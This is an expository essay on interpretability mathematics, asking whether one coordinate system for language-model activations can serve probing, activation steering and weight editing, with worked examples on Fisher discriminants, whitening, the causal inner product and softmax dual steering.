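# Whether one coordinate system for model activations can support readout, intervention and weight editing

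## Activations, weights and the choice of coordinates

A language model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one) by computing many intermediate numbers. The list of numbers it computes at one layer for one token is an *activation*. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out what a model represents. They also use what they learn to detect a concept in an activation, to change the concept while the model runs, and to alter the model's parameters so that the change lasts. Each of these tasks requires a coordinate system for describing activations. It would be convenient to fit one coordinate system and use it for all three, but whether that is possible is partly a question of linear algebra and partly an empirical one.

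Sentiment is a useful example of a concept because it is simple and low-stakes. A film review is usually favourable or unfavourable, while a recipe has hardly any sentiment.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up a starting vector, the embedding, for each token and passes it through a stack of alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

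Layers access the stream only through matrices. A feed-forward layer adds W_out σ(W_in h) to the stream, where h is the activation in the stream and σ is a simple non-linear function. W_in *reads* from the stream and W_out *writes* to it. An attention layer consists of several heads, which move information from one token to another. A head multiplies the activation of each token it can attend to by a value matrix W_V, takes a weighted average of the results, and adds W_O times that average to the stream of the current token. Two more reading matrices, for queries and keys, determine the weights in the average. After the last layer, one more reading matrix, the *unembedding*, turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

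Layers only add to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a later layer's reading matrix by an earlier layer's writing matrix therefore gives a "virtual weight", the strength of the direct connection between the two layers.

### Readout, steering and weight editing

A *readout* is a score computed from an activation. The linear kind, also called a probe, is

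s = w·h,

where w is the readout vector. For sentiment, a researcher collects activations from favourable and unfavourable reviews and fits w so that s is high on the first group and low on the second.

*Steering* changes the activation during a run, most often by addition:

h → h + αv.

Here v is the write vector and α sets the strength. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to pick a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. A common choice of v is the mean difference, which is the average activation on favourable text minus the average on unfavourable text.

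A *weight edit* changes a parameter matrix directly:

W → W + ΔW.

The simplest weight edit has rank one, ΔW = abᵀ. For any input x, (W + abᵀ)x = Wx + (b·x)a, so the edited matrix produces its original output plus the vector a scaled by the score b·x. Even this edit therefore contains a vector that acts as a readout, b, and one that acts as a displacement, a. If W reads from the stream, b is a readout vector for the stream, and if W writes to the stream, a is a write vector.

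A weight edit affects every input until someone subtracts it, whereas steering lasts only while the researcher keeps adding the vector. Researchers have long hoped that one object could do several of these jobs. Ostermann and colleagues recall the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a text-generating network. Fixing its value pushed the generated text towards the chosen sentiment, and its value also tracked the input's sentiment, so one coordinate served as both readout and control. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that in later transformer studies both probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers. This is encouraging, but two methods can work best at the same depth and still need different vectors.

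Any change to a model risks altering behaviour that nobody wanted to touch. Researchers usually measure this *side effect* with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities p before the change and q after it:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with the sum running over all tokens y. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. Suppose a model completing a recipe gives "salt" and "pepper" a probability of 0.5 each, and a sentiment vector shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then about 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The choice of text matters a good deal here. On film reviews a sentiment vector ought to change the predictions, so a large divergence there may just mean that it works. On recipes it is damage.

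The length of a vector added to the activations is a poor measure of how much it changes the model's output. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) perturbed activations in a three-billion-parameter model, varying the direction of the perturbation but not its size. The KL divergence was generally larger in directions to which they had estimated the model to be more sensitive.

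### What a change of coordinates does

The entries of an activation are its coordinates in one particular basis, the one in which the software happens to store them. Any invertible matrix A gives another description of the same activation, h' = Ah. Everything that touches the stream then needs rewriting to match:

| Object | In the old coordinates | In the new coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | h | Ah |
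| Write vector | v | Av |
| Readout vector | w | A⁻ᵀw |
| Matrix that reads from the stream | W | WA⁻¹ |
| Matrix that writes to the stream | W | AW |

Here A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. A write vector is a displacement, the difference between two activations, so it transforms as activations do: A(h + αv) = Ah + αAv. A readout vector must give the same score after the change of coordinates. Since wᵀh = wᵀA⁻¹(Ah), the new readout vector is A⁻ᵀw. The last two lines follow because the rows of a reading matrix are readout vectors and the columns of a writing matrix are write vectors. A weight edit ΔW transforms in the same way as the matrix it modifies.

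A two-dimensional example shows how a change of coordinates affects the comparison between readout and write vectors. Suppose w and v are both (1, 1), and A stretches the first axis tenfold. The write vector becomes (10, 1) and the readout vector becomes (0.1, 1). Their dot product is still 2, so the readout responds to the displacement as before, but the two vectors now point in different directions, with a cosine of about 0.2. They would have stayed identical if A had been a rotation, because A⁻ᵀ equals A for a rotation. Whether the readout vector is the write vector therefore depends on both the concept and the coordinate system, or equivalently, on the concept and the inner product, the rule that fixes lengths and angles and so turns one kind of vector into the other.

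The linear representation hypothesis, the widely held view that models represent concepts as directions, has the same ambiguity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

### Why the model need not change, and where normalisation intervenes

Suppose someone rewrites a whole transformer in the new coordinates. A feed-forward layer then receives Ah instead of h. Its reading matrix W_in A⁻¹ cancels the A, so the non-linear function acts on the same numbers as before, and its writing matrix AW_out puts the result back into the new coordinates. The sum in the stream is Ah + A(layer output) = A(h + layer output), so the next layer also receives its original input multiplied by A. The rewritten unembedding removes the A after the last layer. Virtual weights do not change, since W_in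 A⁻¹ · AW_out = W_in W_out. As *ARO* (2026) explains for rotations, the embedding, all the layers and the output head must share the same A, because the stream adds their contributions together.

The argument leaves out the normalisation that a transformer applies to the activation before each read. The common version, RMSNorm, divides h by its root-mean-square size, which is its length divided by √d for a stream of d dimensions. Rotations preserve length, so they don't change this divisor, but a stretch can change it by different amounts for different activations. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but after the tenfold stretch of the first axis their lengths are about 30.3 and 40.1. The normaliser then divides them by different amounts, and no fixed matrix downstream can correct for that. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that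 any orthogonal change of coordinates (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) leaves the output of an RMSNorm transformer unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds a uniform rescaling to the permitted changes.

LayerNorm, the predecessor of RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns the network into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

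After the division, the model multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. If these gains are left in place, arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the model's function either. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that when every pair of coordinates differs in at least one gain, the only orthogonal changes that still work are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. All five public models checked in the paper meet this condition. Folding the gains into the next reading matrix makes arbitrary rotations possible again.

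His experiments also show that the correct transformation rule matters in practice. He took a low-rank weight update that adapts a 1.5-billion-parameter model to classify sentiment, reordered the model's coordinates and flipped some signs, then converted the update to the new coordinates. The correct rule gave an accuracy of 0.944, compared with 0.945 in the original coordinates. Applying the reordering but ignoring the sign flips gave 0.523, no better than the model without the update.

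The restriction to rotations is quite strict for the network as built, but it comes from the normaliser, which an engineer can change. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a version that stores an extra matrix and uses it to undo the change of coordinates just before computing the length, so that changes other than rotations also leave the function intact. Someone who only wants to analyse a model doesn't need to rewrite it. They can compute Ah outside the network for any invertible A, work in those coordinates and map the result back with A⁻¹. Most of the coordinate systems that researchers propose for readout and steering, including those that involve stretches, are of this sort.

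The stored coordinates of trained models are unusual, so they are not a neutral default. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions, and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values. Yet randomly rotating an RMSNorm version of the model barely changed its test loss. Since the model can compute the same function without those special coordinates, something in training must produce them. They mainly suspected Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales updates one coordinate at a time, and a follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, concludes that Adam is the cause. Whatever the cause, ordinary length and angle in the stored coordinates depend heavily on a few outliers, and anyone who compares a readout vector with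 a write vector by their cosine is, perhaps unknowingly, choosing a geometry.

### One frame or one vector

Two claims are easy to run together at this point. The *weak claim* is that a single coordinate system can hold readout, steering and weight editing, each with its own vector. The *strong claim* is that in a suitable coordinate system the same vector u is right for all of them: u·h measures sentiment, h + αu changes it, and a weight edit built from u changes it for good. (Lee and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" for something else, namely whether all concepts or only some are directions.)

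In its simplest form, the weak claim is always true. The table of transformation rules works for every invertible A, so any frame can represent any readout, write vector or edit. The claim is substantive only if it also requires the frame to be useful, for instance by making it easier to find vectors that work well and have small side effects.

The strong claim can fail, but testing it requires more than one concept. For any single readout vector w and write vector v with w·v > 0, some change of coordinates A stretches the space so that Av and A⁻ᵀw are identical. With several concepts, the same A has to work for all of them. Suppose sentiment has readout vector w₁ and write vector v₁, formality has w₂ and v₂, and the scale of each vector is fixed. If some coordinate system makes each readout vector equal to its own write vector, then w₁·v₂ must equal w₂·v₁. This means that adding the formality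 write vector must change the sentiment score by as much as adding the sentiment write vector changes the formality score. Changing coordinates doesn't alter either number, so if they differ, no A can make both pairs match.

A frame that passes this test shows only that the vectors can be made to match. Each vector must still work well for its own purpose, whether readout, intervention or weight editing. Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can modify it. They credit Park and colleagues with an inner product that unifies the two, but note that the proof covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding.

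If the strong claim is true, a probe fitted on labelled reviews would also supply the steering vector and the weight edit without further fitting, and a successful test of one would be evidence for the others. If only the weak claim is true, each operation needs its own fit and its own test. A researcher who steers with the weights of an accurate probe may then get little effect, or a strong effect along with a large KL divergence on recipes.

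## Why detecting a concept and changing it call for different vectors

A readout vector and a write vector for the same concept can differ even when a researcher computes both from the same activations, because activations also vary for many reasons unrelated to the concept. A good readout has to suppress that unrelated variation, whereas a write vector has to move an activation from one class to the other.

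### The Fisher discriminant

Suppose a researcher records one activation h for each of many favourable and unfavourable reviews. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the two class averages, and let Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ be the mean difference. Reviews within a class also differ, for example in topic or length. The within-class covariance matrix Σ summarises this spread. For any vector u, the variance of the score u·h among reviews of one class is uᵀΣu.

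A readout separates the classes well if the gap between the average scores is large relative to the standard deviation within a class. The ratio is

d′(u) = u·Δμ / √(uᵀΣu).

At its maximum the derivative is zero, which requires Σu to be proportional to Δμ. The solution is the *Fisher discriminant*,

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ,

or any positive multiple of it. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a random favourable review scores higher than a random unfavourable one. It is 0.5 for a useless score, and for such Gaussian classes it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

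The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight on directions in which reviews of the same class vary a lot. The mean difference doesn't include this correction. It is the displacement from the average unfavourable activation to the average favourable one, which makes it an obvious candidate for a write vector. Sadeghi and Becker note that contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, uses this vector up to scale.

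### A two-dimensional example

Let activations have only two coordinates, with Σ = diag(4, 1) and Δμ = (2, 1). Within a class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The Fisher discriminant is

w = (2/4, 1/1) = (0.5, 1).

Its dot product with Δμ is 2, and the lengths of the two vectors are √1.25 and √5. The cosine is therefore 2/2.5 = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The separation along several directions is:

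| Direction of the score | Gap between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (0.5, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Δμ = (2, 1) | 5 | 4.12 | 1.21 | 0.80 |
| First coordinate only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Second coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |

On their own, the two coordinates are equally informative, since the class averages are one standard deviation apart on both. The best readout should let them contribute equally, and w does, because 0.5 times a standard deviation of 2 equals 1 times a standard deviation of 1. With Δμ as the readout vector, the first coordinate contributes four times as much spread as the second, so its noise dominates the score.

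In this example, Δμ works better than w for steering. Adding Δμ to the average unfavourable activation raises the probe's score w·h by 2 and lands exactly on the average favourable activation. Adding 1.6w = (0.8, 1.6) also raises the score by 2, but it moves the first coordinate less than half the distance to the favourable average and overshoots on the second by 60 per cent. A researcher who steers with w and checks the result with the same probe would not notice these errors, because the score is the same in both cases.

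### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and then interpreted the classifiers' weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example with two channels. The first records x₁ = s + d, where s is the signal of interest and d is a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers s perfectly. Half of the weight is therefore on a channel that contains none of the signal. If the signal grows by one unit, the recordings change by (1, 0).

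They call the classifier's weights a *filter* and the change in the recordings a *pattern*. In the terms used for language models, a filter is a readout vector. A pattern is a displacement, and so a possible write vector. Their main theorem converts one into the other. Given a filter w with score s = w·x, they look for a vector a such that

x = as + ε,

where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score (x and s have mean zero here). Taking the covariance of both sides with s gives Cov(x, s) = a·Var(s). Since Cov(x, s) = Σₓw, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, the pattern is

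a = Σₓw / Var(s).

Multiplying the Fisher discriminant w by the within-class covariance Σ gives the difference between the class averages, because Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ. The theorem uses the total covariance Σₓ, which also includes the spread between the two class averages. This changes only the length of the result. Sadeghi and Becker show that Σₓw = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ)Δμ, where π is the share of examples that have the concept. In the two-dimensional example with equal classes, the factor is 1.5, so the pattern still points along (2, 1).

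The filter w and its pattern Δμ share a direction only if w is an eigenvector of the covariance. Haufe and colleagues state that a filter is proportional to its pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, but uncorrelated channels are not sufficient. In the example above, the coordinates are uncorrelated, but the vectors are 37 degrees apart because the variances are unequal. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any direction, Kantorovich's inequality implies that the cosine between w and Δμ is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 4 this bound is 0.8, so the example is the worst case for its covariance. For κ = 100 the bound is about 0.2, which allows an angle of about 79 degrees.

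Correlations between features have a similar effect. In the geometric account given by *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a second feature shears the cloud of activations if its direction is not orthogonal to the concept's. The normal of the best separating plane then tilts away from the direction in which the concept moves the activations.

In language models, a probe's weights can point in a very different direction from its pattern, which is the covariance of the activations with the probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on 150 probes, covering 25 tasks at three layers of two models. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, while the median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The 0.99 follows partly from the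 definitions, because the pattern has to resemble the mean difference if the probe's score closely tracks the labels on the training data. The weights were also less stable. When each probe was trained five times on overlapping sets of questions, the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference.

These measurements only compare vectors with each other, so none of them shows that the pattern is correct. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the pattern with a reference direction. To get this reference, they added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how an image-recognition network's activations changed when the same image gained or lost the concept. At every convolutional layer and on all three controlled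 datasets, the pattern was closer to this change than the weights of a linear classifier were. The classifier weights separated the two classes better, as the theory predicts. This is fairly good evidence that the pattern captures how activations move when a concept enters the input, but it doesn't show whether moving the activations changes the output as desired.

### Whitening makes the two vectors coincide

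Under a change of coordinates h′ = Ah, a write vector v becomes Av and a readout vector w becomes A⁻ᵀw. *Whitening* means choosing A so that the covariance Σ becomes the identity matrix. One choice is A = Σ^(−1/2), the inverse of the symmetric square root of Σ. The mean difference Δμ, a write vector, then becomes Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. The Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ, a readout vector, becomes Σ^(1/2)Σ⁻¹Δμ, which simplifies to the same vector, Σ^(−1/2)Δμ.

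In the example, whitening changes the coordinates from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁/2, x₂). The mean difference (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). The first weight has to double to keep the score the same, so the weight vector (0.5, 1) also becomes (1, 1).

As Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues mention in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025), the whitening matrix is not unique. Any rotation applied after whitening leaves the covariance equal to the identity. The choice of matrix makes no difference here, because the two vectors stay equal under a rotation.

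The read vector w and write vector v of a single concept can always be matched here, so the test is whether several concepts satisfy the symmetry condition w₁·v₂ = w₂·v₁. If wᵢ = Σ⁻¹Δμᵢ and the write vectors are the mean differences, vᵢ = Δμᵢ, then both sides equal Δμ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ₂ and the condition holds automatically.

The within-class covariance, however, differs between concepts. Favourable reviews vary in formality, for example, while formal reviews vary in sentiment. The total covariance Σₓ is the same for every concept if all the labels refer to the same collection of texts. Each concept's Fisher discriminant w is proportional to Σₓ⁻¹Δμ, so whitening once with Σₓ aligns every readout vector with its mean difference. This alignment is no longer guaranteed if the sentiment labels come from film reviews and the formality labels from business letters, because the two collections have different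 covariances.

A version of the strong claim can be proved. If the readout vector is the Fisher discriminant and the write vector is the mean difference, an inner product fitted to activations can make the two coincide for any number of concepts.

The same inner product is also useful for comparing readouts. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) examined how well truthfulness probes carry over from one domain to another. It measured the similarity of two probes by

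wₐᵀΣₓw_b / √(wₐᵀΣₓwₐ · w_bᵀΣₓw_b),

which is their ordinary cosine after whitening, with the covariance taken from the test data. This quantity predicted the AUROC in the new domain almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine in the stored coordinates. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but an effective dimensionality below 100. Two probes can therefore differ in thousands of directions along which the data hardly vary, and still give nearly the same scores.

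### Too few examples to invert the covariance

All of this assumes that Σ is known and has an inverse. In practice Σ has to be estimated, and the estimate often has no inverse because researchers have fewer labelled examples than the stream has dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, estimated their sentiment vectors from at most 1,000 reviews, for activations with several thousand dimensions. The deviations of n examples from their two class averages span at most n − 2 dimensions. The estimated within-class variance is zero in every direction orthogonal to these, so the estimated Σ cannot be inverted.

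The standard remedy is to add a constant λ > 0 to every variance before inverting:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Along an eigenvector of Σ with variance e, this divides the component of Δμ by e + λ. When λ is very large, all the divisors are almost equal and w_λ points along Δμ. As λ shrinks, the correction for the covariance grows, and if Σ has an inverse the limit is the Fisher discriminant. The formula thus defines a continuous family of vectors between the best readout and the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, it runs as follows:

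| λ | Unit vector | Angle to Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.45, 0.89) | 37° | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | (0.73, 0.68) | 16° | 0.83 |
| 10 | (0.84, 0.54) | 6° | 0.81 |
| ∞ | (0.89, 0.45) | 0° | 0.80 |

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of a model's activations, which varies widely between models. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, which is 2.5 in the example. They found τ to be about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. At λ = τ, the formula gives equal weight to the estimated covariance and to a spherical one with the same total variance. They built the family to measure which values of λ work best for readout and which work best for steering.

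The AUROC in the table falls steadily with λ only because the example assumes a known covariance. When the covariance is estimated, the results at small λ are unreliable. If Σ has no inverse, then as λ approaches zero, w_λ approaches the direction of the part of Δμ that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. Every training example of a class gets the same score along that direction, so the training data look perfectly separated, but new examples do vary along it. Logistic-regression probes have a related problem. When the classes are separable and the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the training examples, which need not be the Fisher discriminant.

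Rachmil and colleagues handle the shortage differently. They detect responses that violate an organisation's policy, and for each category of policy they fit the whitening to the compliant responses among only 80 examples. They keep the 15 directions with the largest variance and discard the rest, including all those on which the small-λ limit relies. They treat a response as suspicious if its whitened activation is long. The best model reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 86.0 per cent, while linear probes trained on the same examples reached at most 63.8 per cent. However, their score is a distance from normal behaviour, so it does not provide a single vector for steering.

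Regularisation also affects the conversion from filters to patterns. Haufe and colleagues point out that the pattern of a regularised discriminant is Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, which equals Δμ only when λ is zero. For large λ, its direction approaches that of ΣΔμ, which is (8, 1) in the example and puts far too much weight on the noisy first coordinate. A researcher who wants the mean difference should compute it directly from the class averages instead of recovering it from a heavily regularised probe.

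### What the covariance leaves out

The mean difference and the covariance summarise observed activations and contain no information about later layers. Two models could have the same distribution of activations at some layer, with the Σ and Δμ of the example, but use them differently afterwards. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate to decide how favourable the output will be in one model, and only the second coordinate in the other. The Fisher discriminant, the mean difference and the whitened coordinates are the same for both models. But a unit step along Δμ moves the relevant coordinate by 0.89 in the first model and 0.45 in the second, while a unit step along w moves it by 0.45 in the first and 0.89 in the second. Δμ is therefore the better steering vector of the two in the first model and w is better in the second, and we could not determine which is better for a given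 model from activation data alone, however much we had.

The same gap appears when we look for the smallest displacement that raises the score w·h by a given amount. The shortest one is along w in the stored coordinates and along Δμ in whitened coordinates. In the example, 1.6w and Δμ both raise the score by 2. Their lengths are 1.79 and 2.24 in the stored coordinates, but 1.65 and 1.41 in whitened coordinates. Preferring Δμ therefore means counting a step as small when activations often vary that much in its direction. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep activations within their usual range. If the aim is to avoid side effects on the output, typical variation is only a proxy, since the later layers may respond strongly to a direction in which activations vary little, or not at all to one in which they vary a lot.

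Haufe and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When an experimenter controls brain activity directly, for instance by stimulating neurons with light, and studies the effect on behaviour, they say the analysis needs a different model, one that explains the behaviour. Steering a language model is an experiment of this kind.

The mean difference also includes anything else that correlates with the labels. If the favourable reviews are also more formal, Δμ contains a formality component, and adding Δμ makes the text more formal. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same risk for image classifiers, where the pattern vector can mix an unwanted artefact with features the network ought to use. Whitening doesn't remove the mixture, because the readout fitted to the same labels contains it too.

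Some methods do use the covariance for steering. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) projects the mean difference onto a subspace chosen to exclude nuisance directions. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) limits steering strength so that the steered activation stays consistent with the target class, measuring distance in whitened coordinates. Both can make a displacement cleaner or more typical of real activations, but predicting how the model will react to it still requires information from the model itself. *FishBack* (2026) argues that the metric for steering therefore doesn't need to be fitted to activations. It derives the metric from the network's computation, using the Jacobian to trace how a small change at an intermediate layer alters the output probabilities.

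## Coordinates defined by the model's output

Instead of fitting lengths and angles to activations, researchers can take them from the next-token distribution, so that a step counts as long if it changes the prediction a lot. This is easiest after the last layer, where only the unembedding and the softmax remain. The model then gives token y the probability

P(y | h) = exp(h·γ_y − A(h)), with A(h) = log Σ exp(h·γ_y).

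Here h is the final activation after normalisation, and γ_y is the unembedding vector of token y, its row in the unembedding matrix. The sum runs over all tokens, so A(h) just makes the probabilities add up to one. At earlier layers, researchers use a Jacobian to describe what the remaining layers do.

### The causal inner product

In the log odds of two tokens, A(h) cancels:

log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = h·(γ_queen − γ_king).

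The difference between two unembedding vectors is therefore a readout vector that doesn't have to be fitted to labelled data. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) build their account of concepts on this fact in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They treat a binary concept such as male⇒female as a set of word pairs that differ only in that concept, like "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The concept has a linear representation if the unembedding differences for all these pairs point in the same direction, w. This leads almost immediately to their measurement theorem, which is that the log odds for every pair equal αh·w, where the positive number α depends on the pair.

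Unlike a probe fitted to text, w doesn't pick up concepts that merely correlate with the target, because it comes from the word pairs alone.

For the write vector v, they compare contexts that differ in the target concept but not in others, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. They prove that v must satisfy

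w·v > 0 and w_Z·v = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from the target, where w_Z is the readout vector of Z. Adding cv to the activation changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by a positive multiple of c. The log odds of "roi" against "king" change by a multiple of w_Z·v, which is zero.

It is hard to find enough prompts that differ in exactly one concept, so they compute v from w instead. They look for a *causal inner product* ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀMy, under which the readout vectors of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. Then w_Zᵀ(Mw) = 0 for each separable concept Z, so Mw meets the condition v must satisfy. If w and the readout vectors of d − 1 separable concepts form a basis of the d-dimensional space, only one direction meets this condition, so v must be a multiple of Mw.

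Estimating M from thousands of known concepts would be impractical. Park and colleagues add an assumption about words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, namely that a word's value on one concept is independent of its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man. If the model also has a full basis of mutually separable concepts, M is the inverse covariance of the unembedding vectors, up to one free scale factor per concept. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these factors and set them all to one. For the concepts in the basis this affects only the lengths of the write vectors, though it does change the angles between other concepts. The conversion is then

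v = Cov(γ)⁻¹w.

This method only requires estimating Cov(γ), the covariance of the unembedding matrix, which takes no text. It converts a readout vector w to its write vector by v = Mw, where M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. Since M is symmetric, w₁·v₂ always equals w₂·v₁, so a single change of coordinates makes every readout vector equal to its write vector. Whitening by activation covariance has the same property but uses a different conversion, v = Σw. Neither theory gives a reason to expect Σw and Cov(γ)⁻¹w to be parallel.

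They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They obtained directions for various concepts from word pairs and converted them into write vectors. They report that the estimated inner product reflected the semantic relations between concepts and that the vectors could be used to measure and change those concepts. These results support the strong claim for one model, after the last layer, and for concepts expressed as a choice between two words.

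One weakness of the intervention theorem is that it only covers the odds within pairs of tokens. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and Todd Nief, raises this objection. An intervention can leave the odds of "king" against "King" unchanged while both words lose most of their probability to a third token, so a theory that controls side effects has to consider the whole distribution.

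### Softmax geometry and dual steering

The 2026 paper starts from the KL divergence between the predictions at two activations, h and h′. From the softmax formula,

log P(y | h) − log P(y | h′) = (h − h′)·γ_y + A(h′) − A(h).

Averaging over tokens drawn from the prediction at h gives

D(P_h ‖ P_h′) = A(h′) − A(h) − φ(h)·(h′ − h),

where φ(h) = Σ P(y | h)γ_y is the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction. It is also the gradient of A at h. The right-hand side is therefore the height of the convex function A above its own tangent, which mathematicians call a *Bregman divergence*.

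The vector φ(h) provides a second set of coordinates. If A is strictly convex, h and φ(h) determine each other, so both describe the same distribution. Park and colleagues call h the primal coordinates and φ(h) the dual coordinates. A straight line in one is usually curved in the other. Suppose one context gives "Paris", "Berlin" and "the" probabilities of 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20, and another swaps the probabilities of "Paris" and "Berlin". At the midpoint in primal coordinates, the probabilities are about 0.235, 0.235 and 0.53, so "the", which is fairly likely in both contexts, becomes more probable. At the midpoint in dual coordinates, the probabilities are the averages 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, as long as the three unembedding vectors don't lie on one line. Park and colleagues report the same pattern in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. At the primal midpoint between "a black dog"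 and "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable than at either endpoint.

Now suppose a probe β gives the log odds of a concept as β·h + b. The usual way to steer with it is to add β to h. Park and colleagues call this a type mismatch, because β is a readout vector and h is an activation. They look instead for the activation h′ that reaches a chosen score, β·h′ = c, with the smallest divergence D(P_h ‖ P_h′). The gradient of this divergence with respect to h′ is φ(h′) − φ(h). At a constrained minimum it must be a multiple of β, so

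φ(h′) = φ(h) + tβ.

They call this *dual steering*, since it adds the probe vector to the dual coordinates.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the only tokens are "father", "mother" and "friend", with unembedding vectors (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). At h = (−1, 1), their probabilities are 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The log odds of "mother" against "father" are 2h₁, so the probe points along (1, 0). To make "mother" and "father" equally likely, we need to move to h₁ = 0.

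| | Activation | father | mother | friend | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 1) | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0 |
| Add the probe to h | (0, 1) | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.303 nats |
| Dual steering | (0, 1.43) | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.107 | 0.293 nats |

Ordinary steering makes "friend" more likely, even though the word has no gender. Dual steering doesn't change its probability, because the second dual coordinate is P(father) + P(mother), and steering along the probe keeps that sum fixed. Park and colleagues prove more generally that if the distribution factorises into the target concept and everything else, dual steering minimises the divergence in everything else. The proof also requires activations with the same probe score to have the same concept probability, which they acknowledge is a stringent condition.

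A small step dh changes the dual coordinates by Cov[γ | h]dh, where Cov[γ | h] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors when tokens come from the model's current prediction. The write vector at h is therefore

v = Cov[γ | h]⁻¹β.

This has the same form as the conversion for the causal inner product. The two are identical at h = 0, where all tokens are equally likely, but at any other activation the softmax version weights tokens by their probability at that activation. In the example, the best direction changes from (1, 0.76) at the start to (1, 0) at the end. The strong claim therefore holds locally, because at each activation one inner product converts every probe into a write vector. But no fixed linear change of coordinates works at every activation.

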